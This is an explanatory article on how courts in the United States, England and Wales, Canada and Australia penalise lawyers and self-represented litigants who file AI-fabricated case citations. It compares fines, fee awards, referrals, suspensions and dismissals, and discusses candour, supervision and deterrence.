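Candour affects penalties more than any other factor in these orders. In *Lnu*, Mike Sethi signed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". He later filed a correction calling these typographical errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, which are real cases but did not support his points. At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds repeatedly told the judges that no one had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Both men accepted that AI was the probable source only after the court ordered them to show cause. The court suspended them from practising before it for six months and, according to Hoodline (2026), fined them $2,500 each. The panel said lesser sanctions might have been enough if the correction had disclosed the AI use and included an apology.

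Elrod likewise wrote that Hersh would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. A federal judge in California treated a lawyer's attempt to hide AI use as evidence of bad faith, according to Mealey's *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026). The lawyer must pay $2,500 and file a declaration in every case in which he appears. The Eleventh Circuit referred another lawyer for discipline after he failed to explain how defective quotations had got into his brief, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Refers Atty For Discipline Over Suspected AI Entries*.

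Courts reduce fines for candour, but a candid lawyer in one court can still be fined more than an evasive lawyer in another. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 and called the amount "conservative" because he had expressed remorse and said the errors were unintentional. Hersh was evasive and paid $2,500. In *Benjamin v. Costco* (2025), a New York federal judge fined a candid lawyer $1,000.

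An Oregon appeals court has tried to make penalties more predictable. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* (2025), it set fines of $500 per false citation and $1,000 per made-up quotation or misstatement of the law, for a total of $2,000 in that case. At those rates, Hersh's 16 quotations alone would have cost her $16,000, and Keefe, whose two briefs contained 46 hallucinations, would have owed at least $23,000. Rothstein-Youakim fined Keefe $1,500, including $500 for answering the show-cause order more than a month late, although she also made him pay the other side's fees for answering his faulty brief. Fixed rates are easy to apply, but they don't take a lawyer's honesty into account when setting the fine.

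Courts weigh repeated errors most heavily when they follow a warning. In June 2025 a Texas magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case, but spared her a fine because he trusted that she had learned her lesson. She then swore that her firm had acted to reinforce diligence and candour, and filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. While Irion was briefing the *Whiting* appeals, a trial court suspended him for five years for lying to it. By contrast, Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* describes a judge who imposed no further sanction because the new errors were made around the same time as those already sanctioned. That seems right, since a lawyer can heed a warning only after receiving it. A single lapse can still bring a sanction, as in Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026).

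The clients in *Lnu* won their case despite the fake citations, but Howe's client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The danger to a client was greatest in New Mexico, where Stephen Aarons was appealing the murder conviction of Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence. According to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". The output included invented police testimony and witnesses, and Aarons put it in his brief.

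In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board. The justices said he had shown a lack of remorse and of concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. A public defender has taken over the appeal. Checking citations would not have caught the invented witness. A lawyer can look up a precedent in a public database, but someone must compare the brief with the trial record to find a witness who was made up.

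Delegating work does not help a lawyer's defence, and poor supervision can itself be a breach. At Sethi's firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. The firm had banned AI and told the writers to check their citations, but nobody made sure they did. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the judge sanctioned one lawyer over a brief with a fake citation. The judge then called on another lawyer, Lenden Webb, to answer for failing to supervise and for ignoring court orders, and sanctioned him too. Courts can also make firms pay. At the end of 2025, an Illinois judge ordered a large firm to pay $49,500 towards its opponent's fees and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

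### From a fine to the loss of the case

Elrod notes that a court may simply admonish a lawyer who made an unintentional first mistake and has already apologised. The next step up is a fine, usually of a few thousand dollars. An order to pay the opponent's legal fees often costs more than the fine, because the amount depends on how much work the false citations caused. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* (2026), an Alabama federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise.

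Some judges remove the lawyers from the case. Bush cites *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama, as an example of disqualification for similar conduct. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers in June 2026 and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years. When both sides are at fault, ordering one to pay the other's fees makes little sense because neither clearly deserves the money. Removing the lawyers avoids that problem, but both clients then have to find new ones.

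The heaviest penalty is to end the case. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2026), an Oregon federal judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims after their lawyers repeatedly broke court rules, including by filing what looked like hallucinated authorities. A New York federal judge also ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false AI citations. In October 2026 the judge ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the sanctioned lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

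Judges combine these penalties, so the table below is ordered by the most serious part of each one.

| Penalty | Case | Conduct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001 and a training course | Federal court in California, 2026 | A single filing with fake citations | Mealey's |
| $2,500 | *Fletcher*, 2026 | 21 errors and evasive answers | Elrod |
| $5,000, contempt, referral | New Mexico murder appeal, 2026 | Invented witnesses and testimony | The Jerusalem Post |
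| $15,000 each, all fees on appeal, double costs | *Whiting*, 2026 | Over two dozen errors, defiance, earlier discipline | Bush |
| More than $55,000 in fees, referral | *Heimkes*, 2026 | Several faulty filings, in bad faith | UIC Law Library |
| Removal without pay, referral | *Farris*, 2026 | Three false quotations, candidly admitted | Sixth Circuit |
| Three-month suspension, more than $47,000 in fees, removal | *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, 2026 | Fabricated citations in several documents | UIC Law Library |
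| Six-month suspension and $2,500 each | *Lnu*, 2026 | Fake cases passed off as typing errors | Ninth Circuit |
| Removal; two-year bar for two lawyers | *Withers*, 2026 | Invented citations on both sides | Steptoe |
| Permanent dismissal, $15,500, over $94,000 in fees | *Couvrette*, 2026 | Apparent hallucinations and repeated rule-breaking | UIC Law Library |

Howe's removal, in the middle of the table, is better understood as protection for his client, who needed a lawyer the court could trust. As a punishment, it looks harsh for an honest man with a clean record. Dismissing a case, by contrast, penalizes the client for the lawyer's conduct. Bush declined to sanction the client, Whiting, because he had seen no evidence that Whiting took part in the misconduct. Rothstein-Youakim struck Keefe's briefs but let his clients file new ones, had the court write to them directly, and forbade Keefe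 to pass the fine on to them. Sparing the client is fairer unless the client was involved in the misconduct or other penalties have failed.

### Co-signers, local counsel and opponents who do not notice

A lawyer who signs a colleague's brief takes on the same duty to check it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming federal judge fined the lawyer who drafted a filing with fake cases $3,000, and fined each colleague who signed it $1,000 because they were less involved. In *Lnu*, the court suspended Rounds, who had not signed the briefs, for what he told the judges about them.

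A lawyer with no licence in a state can ask to appear there for a single case, known as appearing *pro hac vice*, but courts commonly require a locally licensed lawyer to take part too. This lawyer, called local counsel, may do little beyond signing and filing, but can still be penalised. In *Couvrette*, the judge had warned local counsel to participate meaningfully, found that he had not, and ordered him to pay 15% of the defendants' fees for the affected briefing, or more than $14,000. The out-of-state lawyer had to pay the rest, about $80,000.

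A Delaware magistrate judge was more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of the three lawyers who had broken professional conduct rules. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. His acceptance of blame probably mattered more than the late delivery, because the duty to read before signing has no exception for late briefs.

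Opposing lawyers can lose money too if they fail to notice false citations. In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the winning side its fees, because that side had not reported the fabrications and had apparently learned of them only from the show-cause order, according to the University of Wisconsin law blog WisBlawg (2025). LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect and report an opponent's fake citations.

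The winners in *Noland* lost a chance to recover fees because they missed the fake citations, but the court did not punish anyone for missing them. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* therefore calls detection a form of financial self-defence. Later orders fit that description. The city's lawyers in *Whiting* questioned the citations in a footnote and recovered all their fees. U.S. Bank's lawyers told the Florida court that two of Keefe's cases did not say what he claimed, and they will recover the cost of answering his brief. The lawyers who won nearly $39,000 in New York had uncovered the false citations themselves.

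This is somewhat unfair to the opponent, who has to spend hours checking someone else's work and recovers the fees for that time only if the checking finds an error and the judge agrees to an award. But lawyers already have good reason to read the cases cited against their clients, and those who do will usually notice when a case cannot be found. Withholding fees is harder to justify when the errors are subtle misquotations.

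### Do fines deter?

Bush chose $15,000 partly because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", and pointed to the steady flow of new cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, writes that he has warned lawyers about the problem since 2023 and that some still have not learned. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases with AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

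Those numbers are limited evidence against fines, because growing use of AI could explain the rise even if fines have made each lawyer more careful. The counts also don't show that larger fines would work better. Charlotin's quarterly counts fell recently, after the heavier penalties of early 2026, but he attributes the fall mostly to better tools.

A rough calculation supports Bush's view of small fines. Suppose that checking a brief takes ten hours, that a lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour, and that skipping the check carries a 5% chance of a sanction. Skipping the check saves $2,000 of time. A $2,500 fine has an expected cost of only $125, so it should not deter someone who thinks only about money. A fee award of $55,000 has an expected cost of $2,750, more than the time saved. Raising the chance of getting caught would have a similar effect, and the refusal of fees in *Noland* gives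 opponents a reason to check citations.

But few of the lawyers in these cases seem to have made such a calculation. Aarons said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts, and Keefe said much the same. If they were telling the truth, a larger fine would not have deterred them, because they did not think they were taking a risk. Judges no longer accept ignorance as an excuse. At Aarons's hearing, Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked whether he watched the news. Still, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases can trust a legal publisher's product, as Howe appears to have done.

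A sanction may also harm a lawyer more than a small fine suggests, because the order names the lawyer and other courts read it. T. Michael Morgan was one of the lawyers sanctioned in the Wyoming case *Wadsworth*, where his firm's own AI platform had invented eight cases. Calvert reports that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there, citing that sanction and finding no sign that he had learned from it. For a lawyer with a national practice, such a refusal could easily matter more than the fine.

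But heavier penalties can discourage lawyers from reporting fake citations they discover after filing. A lawyer has good reason to report one if doing so means a fine of a few hundred dollars and lying risks suspension. If either would end the lawyer's career, some will keep quiet and hope that nobody checks. The case for heavy penalties is therefore strongest against lawyers who lie or reoffend, and much weaker against someone like Howe.

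These orders also serve purposes other than deterrence. Fee awards compensate an opponent for unnecessary work, and referrals let a licensing body decide whether a lawyer is fit to practise. Rothstein-Youakim used a fine, a fee award and a referral together, calling them the minimum needed to deter. She added that her court might be less lenient with fines in future.

### Arguments that pass a citation check

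A filing can waste a court's time even if the lawyer has verified every citation. In September 2026 three Florida appeals judges criticised Jaclyn Soroka, a family lawyer, for filings they described as "AI slop". Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, quotes their complaint about "frivolous, scattershot arguments" and their warning that busy courts could be overwhelmed by such documents. Soroka denied using AI to generate court filings. Given a chance to explain herself, she submitted 82 pages, and in October the judges referred her to the Florida Bar (Colliander (2026), *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp*, in Swedish). The criticisms in both reports concern length, coherence and merit, and neither report mentions invented cases.

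Before chatbots, a lawyer who wanted to raise twenty weak points had to spend time writing each one, which discouraged padding. With AI, writing them takes almost no time, but the judge and the opponent still have to read them. Better research tools will not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a weak argument with accurate citations takes longer to dismiss than one that cites a non-existent case.

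Courts' existing rules against frivolous filings apply no matter who or what wrote the document. This matters in a case like Soroka's, where the lawyer denies using AI and the judges have only the style of the writing to go on. They could call her motion frivolous without deciding whether she had used AI. But frivolousness is much harder to establish than a fabricated citation. Judges who want to penalise padding must still do the reading they complain about, because somebody has to read all of an argument to decide that it has no merit. Rule 11 also protects serious arguments for changing the law, which may look weak at first.

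## How do courts outside the United States treat lawyers who file fabricated citations?

Like US judges, judges in England and Wales, Canada and Australia expect lawyers to check their citations, but they leave more of the punishment to professional regulators. When they order a lawyer to pay, the money usually goes to the other side as compensation.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, in which the High Court dealt with two unrelated cases on 6 June 2025. Other judges had referred both cases under the *Hamid* jurisdiction, the court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

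### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed a decision that he was not a priority for housing. A charity, Haringey Law Centre, ran his case and instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister (one still in training), to write the legal grounds. In England, solicitors usually manage a case, while barristers draft arguments and speak in court.

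Her grounds cited five cases that do not exist. One, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but under the Act a council only "may" do so.

The council's solicitor could not find the cases and said so in February 2025. The law centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies, but she never produced them. In March she drafted a reply that called the errors "cosmetic". Victor Amadigwe, the centre's solicitor, asked only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we" before it was sent. In April Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He rejected Forey's claim that she kept copies of her cases in a box and a list of what each had decided, because she could not have photocopied cases that did not exist.

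Forey told the High Court that she had not used AI for legal research, though she said she might have read AI summaries of search results without realising what they were. The judges reasoned that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement. Both would be contempt of court, which means interfering with the administration of justice, so the judges did not have to decide whether she had used AI. Their reasoning leaves out the possibility that she copied an AI summary unknowingly, but she had given them no evidence of that.

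The judges still chose not to start contempt proceedings. Such proceedings are too summary to settle disputed facts easily, and the court could not have used them to examine the people responsible for training and supervising Forey. She was also very junior, and a judge had already criticised her publicly. The High Court said its decision not to pursue her for contempt was not a precedent. It referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and Amadigwe to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). It cleared the centre's paralegal, who had passed every query on to Amadigwe or Forey.

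The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, was a claim for £89.4 million. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and many of the others were misquoted or irrelevant. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it without checking. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge deciding the application. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the citation was false, because a deliberate deception would have been bound to fail. It found no basis for contempt but referred him to the SRA, although he had already reported himself.

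### From a public rebuke to the police

The High Court set out the responses open to a judge and stated a condition for using most of them. It stated none for striking out, so that row of the table is based on *Bandla v SRA* (2025), an earlier decision that the court described.

| Response | When an English court can use it |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Always, but it will rarely be enough by itself |
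| Wasted costs order | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, this caused unnecessary costs, and an order is just |
| Striking out | The fake citations amount to an abuse of the court's process |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer files false citations |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
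| Referral to the police | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime |

Negligence can never amount to contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. A judge first asks whether the lawyer may have committed a contempt, then whether proceedings are worth starting. In Forey's case, the answer to the first question was yes and to the second no. The most serious possible charge, perverting the course of justice, has a maximum sentence of life in prison. The High Court knew of one barrister who had been jailed for that offence over a fake authority. The sentence was 12 months, and the case did not involve AI.

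The list does not include an ordinary fine like those US judges impose under Rule 11. An English judge who wants to punish a careless lawyer, and not just compensate the opponent, must therefore criticize the lawyer publicly or refer the lawyer to another authority.

The High Court also said that the people who run legal practices must take practical measures to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands the duties that apply to AI use. This includes managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers, the senior barristers who lead groups of self-employed colleagues. Judges at future *Hamid* hearings will ask whether they have done so. The court observed that regulators had already published plenty of guidance and that guidance alone had not worked. But it did not specify any measures or any penalty for leaders who take none, so enforcement depends largely on whether later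 judges ask about them.

### How later judges applied *Ayinde*

The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, also has the power to hold *Hamid* hearings. In *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), a barrister, Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, had cited an invented Court of Appeal decision called *Y (China)*, and a lower tribunal had allowed the appeal to go ahead partly on the point he had cited it for. At a hearing two weeks after *Ayinde*, the judges asked him to show them the relevant passage. He offered two other cases instead, but neither helped. The judges gave him a copy of *Ayinde* and told him to consider his position over lunch. When he came back, he said that he had looked the case up on ChatGPT and that it was genuine.

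Rahman then wrote to the tribunal that he had meant to cite a genuine case with the same reference number. He did not accept that ChatGPT had invented *Y (China)* until his *Hamid* hearing in July. The tribunal found the letter dishonest and referred him to the Bar Standards Board. It ruled out contempt and a police referral because he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases. That decision seems generous, since he already had a judgment warning of exactly this when he went back to ChatGPT. It is also hard to reconcile with *Ayinde*, where the High Court treated a false denial as a possible contempt in itself. One difference is that Forey made her denial in a formal witness statement, while Rahman wrote a letter.

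Other decisions concern firms whose staff filed documents that no solicitor had checked. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), heard in the County Court at Birmingham, an administrator used LEAP, a case-management product with a built-in AI research feature, to draft an application that cited two invented cases. A staff member signed it above the printed name of the solicitor, Raphael Newton, and the firm filed it before he had read it. Newton pointed out that many firms use LEAP and that the Law Society promotes it. Judge Charman accepted that using the software was probably reasonable, but he faulted the firm for what it did with the output. He was surprised that Newton had not heard of *Ayinde* four months after the High Court decided it.

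The Upper Tribunal went further on supervision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). Zubair Rasheed, a solicitor with 15 years' unblemished practice, filed grounds with four wrong citations. One was a garbled version of a decision by Judge Blundell, who was reading the papers. Rasheed first said a trainee had written the grounds. Under questioning, he changed this to a "very junior caseworker", and it then emerged that the person was his brother. The tribunal held that a supervisor who misses fake citations in a junior's work is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses them in their own, because the supervisor also fails the junior. In the US case *Wadsworth*, by contrast, the drafter paid the largest fine.

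The same decision shows how easily a lawyer can use AI without meaning to. Another adviser, Tahir Mohammed, had cited a non-existent case called *Horleston*, and his best guess was that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident. When the judges tried Google's AI themselves, it named the Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided *Horleston*, then gave different names when the question was reworded.

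Judges have also applied *Ayinde* to lawyers who do not sign the documents. CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* reports that in December 2025 the High Court warned that lawyers who help unrepresented parties behind the scenes risk referral or even contempt if they are connected to fake citations. But judges hesitate to use contempt. In a 2026 case, a solicitor had signed a statement of truth on a document containing a paralegal's unchecked research. Solicitor News reports that Judge Grimshaw called this "inexcusable" but declined to start contempt proceedings.

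The Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious citations in the second half of 2025, despite the publicity around *Ayinde*. It has since changed its claim form for judicial review, a type of challenge to official decisions. The lawyer must now confirm that each authority exists, can be found at the reference given and supports the point. As with US fines, the increase is only weak evidence that referrals fail to deter lawyers.

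### Canada and Australia

Canadian judges had to decide early on how to treat a lawyer who was careless but honest. In *Zhang v Chen* (2024), a British Columbia family case, Ke, the lawyer for a father who wanted his children to visit him in China, cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The mother's lawyers asked the court to make Ke personally pay "special costs", which are set at a higher rate. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that they wanted both to punish her and to recover the time they had spent looking for the cases. Justice Masuhara called such an award an "extraordinary step" and found that Ke had not intended to deceive the court, according to Law360 Canada's *Generative AI still no substitute for professional expertise B.C. judge says* (2024). He refused special costs but ordered Ke to pay ordinary costs herself, as Global News' *Court hits B.C. lawyer with costs over fake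 AI-generated cases* (2024) reports. The Law Society also opened an investigation.

*Ko v Li*, a 2025 Ontario case, was at first about a lawyer's carelessness and later about her honesty. Justice Fred Myers received a written argument with fake citations and ordered the lawyer, Jisuh Lee, to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt. According to McCarthy Tétrault, Lee removed the fake cases, apologised in court, promised at least six hours of training and explained that her staff had prepared the document partly with ChatGPT. Myers dropped the matter in May. In his reasons, reproduced in Sookman (2025), he said that the show-cause process had already achieved everything a contempt hearing was for, and that press coverage had made Lee notorious.

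*The Saga of Ko v. Li* (Kosa and Maitman-Markowski, 2025) reports that Lee had told the court that a student under her supervision wrote the document. On 4 December Myers referred Lee to Ontario's Attorney General for criminal contempt proceedings. *From hallucination to indictment* (Escott, 2025) attributes the referral to a lie told to the judge to cover up the original failure. The referral is a much more serious step than any Myers took over the fake cases themselves, though it is not a conviction.

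The leading Australian example involves a Victorian solicitor whom the court called "Mr Dayal" to protect his identity. In 2024 he gave a family court judge a list of authorities generated by legal software with an AI feature. When the judge could not find the authorities, he admitted he had not checked the list. He apologised unconditionally and reimbursed the other side for the adjourned hearing, according to The Australia Today's *Melbourne lawyer first in Australia sanctioned for using ChatGPT in court case*. Judge Humphreys accepted the apology and thought he was unlikely to do it again. Lawyers Weekly reports that she still referred him to the regulator, because the growing use of AI in legal work meant an investigation was in the public interest.

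The Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025) reports that from August 2025 Mr Dayal could no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and could work only as an employee. Mondaq adds that he must practise under supervision for two years, during which he and his supervisor must report quarterly.

### Who pays

In all three countries, the lawyer or the firm usually pays, not the client. Charman ordered Newton's firm to pay the university's costs because the failure was mainly one of management. He stressed that a wasted costs order is compensation, not punishment. In *Ayinde*, the council still owed costs on the housing claim itself, so Ritchie could also make the lawyers bear the loss by reducing their fees. He disallowed £2,000 of Forey's fees and £5,000 of the law centre's, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake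 citations” to court*. Including the £4,000 in wasted costs, the fake cases cost Forey and the law centre a total of £11,000, unless they could recover the disallowed fees elsewhere.

Compensation goes to the people who lost time, and charging the firm puts the cost on those who can change its procedures. But unlike a US-style fine, the amount depends on how many hours the opponent spent, which has little to do with how badly the lawyer behaved. If the opponent spots a fake in ten minutes, even a reckless lawyer owes very little. If a judge finds it, as in both Upper Tribunal decisions, the public bears much of the cost.

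Courts also spend time assessing compensation. In Birmingham, the firm replaced the faulty application within four days, but the two fake cases led to two witness statements and two hearings in October.

A client can still suffer for a lawyer's fabricated citations if a judge strikes out the case. In *Bandla*, a solicitor appealing against the loss of his licence cited 25 cases that did not exist, and the judge struck out the appeal. That decision was relatively easy because the solicitor was also the litigant. Striking out an innocent client's case would have the same drawback as dismissal in the United States.

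### Who punishes

A regulator can investigate more than the document at issue. Rasheed's brother had worked on several other files, though nobody could say how many. A tribunal deciding one case had no practical way to review them. Regulators can also impose more precise penalties. The limits on Dayal's licence directly address the risk that he would again file something unchecked, and they let him keep earning a living. The six-month suspensions in *Lnu* covered only practice before the Ninth Circuit.

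The main drawback of referring lawyers to regulators is delay. The Upper Tribunal had already referred Mujeebur Rahman to the Bar Standards Board in January 2025 over other concerns, including whether he was competent. He drafted the grounds citing *Y (China)* in March and was still defending them in June. Dayal kept an unrestricted licence until the year after his referral. When his penalty became public, the Law Society Gazette noted that regulators in England and Wales had not yet dealt with a similar case.

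The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) has since decided its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. Abishek Kumar, who was on the English register of foreign lawyers, faced disciplinary charges after a conviction for knowingly employing someone who had no right to work in the UK. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that his written defence contained false citations generated by AI. The tribunal struck him off the register, even though he admitted the errors and nobody alleged dishonesty. It did not count typing errors in citations as misconduct. Because Kumar also had a criminal conviction, the decision is a poor guide to the sanction a solicitor with a clean record would receive.

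### What honesty is worth

*Ayinde* lists an immediate, full and truthful explanation among the factors that judges should weigh. Honesty does more to protect a lawyer from contempt than from a referral. Hussain and Dayal both admitted their mistakes and apologised, and judges still referred them to their regulators. The Upper Tribunal did not refer Mohammed because he had reported himself the day before his hearing, but it said it would have done so otherwise. The regulator hears about the case either way, so an honest lawyer mainly gains a better plea in mitigation. At least one barrister has since self-reported, according to Inner Temple Library's *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton* (2026).

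US courts give lawyers a clearer reason to own up quickly, because candour tends to reduce the penalty itself. When referral to the regulator is almost automatic, however, a careless lawyer cannot avoid it with a good apology, and judges do not have to guess how sincere the apology is.

Myers's first decision in *Ko v Li* shows how hard that is to judge. He ended the contempt process within weeks, after the lawyer explained and apologised, but seven months later he referred the same lawyer for prosecution. Questioning in person can bring out more. At his hearing, Mohammed disclosed that he had also pasted clients' Home Office letters into ChatGPT, which the tribunal considered a breach of confidentiality. Rasheed sought leniency, but his answers about his brother and his missing case records strengthened the case for referral. However, getting these answers took three judges part of a day,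 and the tribunal's main complaint about fake citations is that they waste its time.

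## What happens when people without a lawyer file fabricated citations?

When people without a lawyer file fabricated citations, judges most often respond with a warning. Some of these litigants have had to pay money or have lost their cases, but in the best-documented dismissals, the litigants had kept citing invented cases after a judge challenged them.

Much of the reasoning that judges apply to lawyers fits self-represented litigants badly. These litigants generally lack a lawyer's training in finding and reading cases, and they have no licence for a regulator to restrict. They often lack the paid database access that lawyers usually have, and they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. In *Al-Hamim* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals observed that some discover "later to their chagrin" that their filings contain hallucinations.

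### The duties that remain

Rule 11 still applies to people without a lawyer, since it covers everyone who signs a court filing. In the Tenth Circuit's *Robinson v. Oglala Sioux Tribe* (2026), Shantell Robinson sued for $75 million, alleging that a Native American tribe and several others had stolen her financial software. The judges read her appeal brief generously, as US courts must when a litigant has no lawyer, and found in it a barely stated challenge to the Rule 11 penalty. But they held her to the same procedural rules as everyone else.

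It is reasonable to require a layperson to check that a case exists. Looking up a citation on CourtListener is free and takes no legal training, but judging whether a real case supports an argument often requires training. The Tenth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), calling Rashonna Moore's failure to verify that her cases existed the "principal misuse" of AI and her failure to check what two real cases supported the "lesser misuse".

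### From a warning to dismissal

In the entries counted here from Charlotin's database, judges warned or admonished self-represented litigants more often than lawyers but ordered them to pay less often. As the database stood in late January 2026, its hundred entries for 3–15 December and 13–26 January included 61 for self-represented litigants and 36 for lawyers. Judges warned or admonished 28 of the self-represented litigants (46%) and 8 of the lawyers (22%). They ordered 7 people in each group to pay, or 11% of the self-represented litigants and 19% of the lawyers. Charlotin records no outcome for another 13 of the self-represented litigants.

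These are small numbers, and individual outcomes vary widely. The examples below all come from those hundred entries.

| Response | Case | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| No sanction recommended | *Massetti v. Greenspring* (federal court, Florida) | The plaintiff had tried to correct the citations and had dropped the case |
| Material ignored | *Lepp v. Mallett* (federal court, Michigan) | A "Legal Analysis Report" from ChatGPT cited false authorities |
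| Warning | *Suday v. Suday* (Texas appeals court) | Six cases appeared fictitious, but the judges still decided the merits |
| Warning | *Lutfi v. Tucker* (Australian family court) | One fabricated case |
| Limit on future filings | *Thornton v. Flathead County* (federal court, Montana) | The plaintiff must file a paper copy of every authority cited |
| $500 | *Zhang v. Driscoll* (federal court, California) | One fabricated case and two misrepresented ones |
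| C$1,000 in costs | *Barrette v Wevers* (Alberta) | Two fabricated cases and a fabricated legal rule |
| $64,235 in fines and costs | *Howell v. Vashisht-Rota* (California appeals court) | Fabricated, misquoted and misrepresented cases |
| Permanent dismissal recommended | *Peters v. Banner Health* (federal court, Texas) | A fabricated case and a false quotation from ChatGPT |

Self-representation makes a light penalty more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The litigant in *Howell* has to pay more than 25 times the fine that the lawyer in *Fletcher* received.

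Two Tenth Circuit appeals from early 2026 show the difference that legal training makes when people represent themselves. The court sanctioned Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer, for misusing AI in her appeal against Frontier Airlines. A month later, it only warned Kevin Biglow, who is not a lawyer, about his apparent misuse of AI in a dispute with Dell.

Litigants have less excuse for citing a fabricated case after a court has warned them about an earlier one. Moore's brief cited eleven cases that the judges could not find. They ordered her to produce copies or explain where the cases had come from, and to identify any AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used. She replied 17 days late and blamed "inconsistences" in citation formats. To support that explanation, she cited *Cohen v. United States*, which was also invented.

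The Tenth Circuit dismissed Moore's appeal as a sanction. It also ordered her, in any future filing there, to state under penalty of perjury whether she had used generative AI and to verify that every case she cites exists. The dismissal changed little, because the judges had already rejected the appeal on its merits. But they warned that other litigants, with or without lawyers, might lose their appeals without any ruling on the merits.

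Robinson lost more, because no court will now decide her claims against most of the defendants. At least four of her filings contained non-existent or misrepresented authorities. She had also submitted a photograph that she admitted was not authentic, flooded the court with frivolous motions and emailed threats of physical harm. The trial judge had warned her that she risked dismissal. On appeal, she insisted that all her citations were verifiable, but her brief cited another invented case.

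In *Robinson*, the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal after reviewing the five factors the trial judge had weighed: the harm to the defendants, the interference with the court's work, the litigant's fault, whether the judge had warned her, and whether a lesser penalty would do. To dismiss a case, a judge must also find clear and convincing evidence of "willfulness, bad faith, or some fault". An honest first mistake should rarely meet that test. *Robinson* is weak support for dismissing a case over fake citations alone, because the judges suggested that the litigant's threats were the most important part of her misconduct.

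In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending* (2025), a magistrate judge in Colorado found that the plaintiffs had broken Rule 11. According to *ai sanction cases archive* (2025), a summary of such cases, the magistrate recommended striking some of their filings and requiring a detailed certification with later ones, but also referred them to a free legal clinic for help with research. This seems a better response to ignorance than a fine, which punishes people for not checking citations but doesn't show them how to check.

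In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer challenging HMRC, the UK tax authority, gave the First-tier Tribunal summaries of nine of its own decisions that supported her, none of which was genuine. The Society for Computers and Law's *False citations* describes the case as the first reported UK decision to find that AI had created a litigant's authorities.

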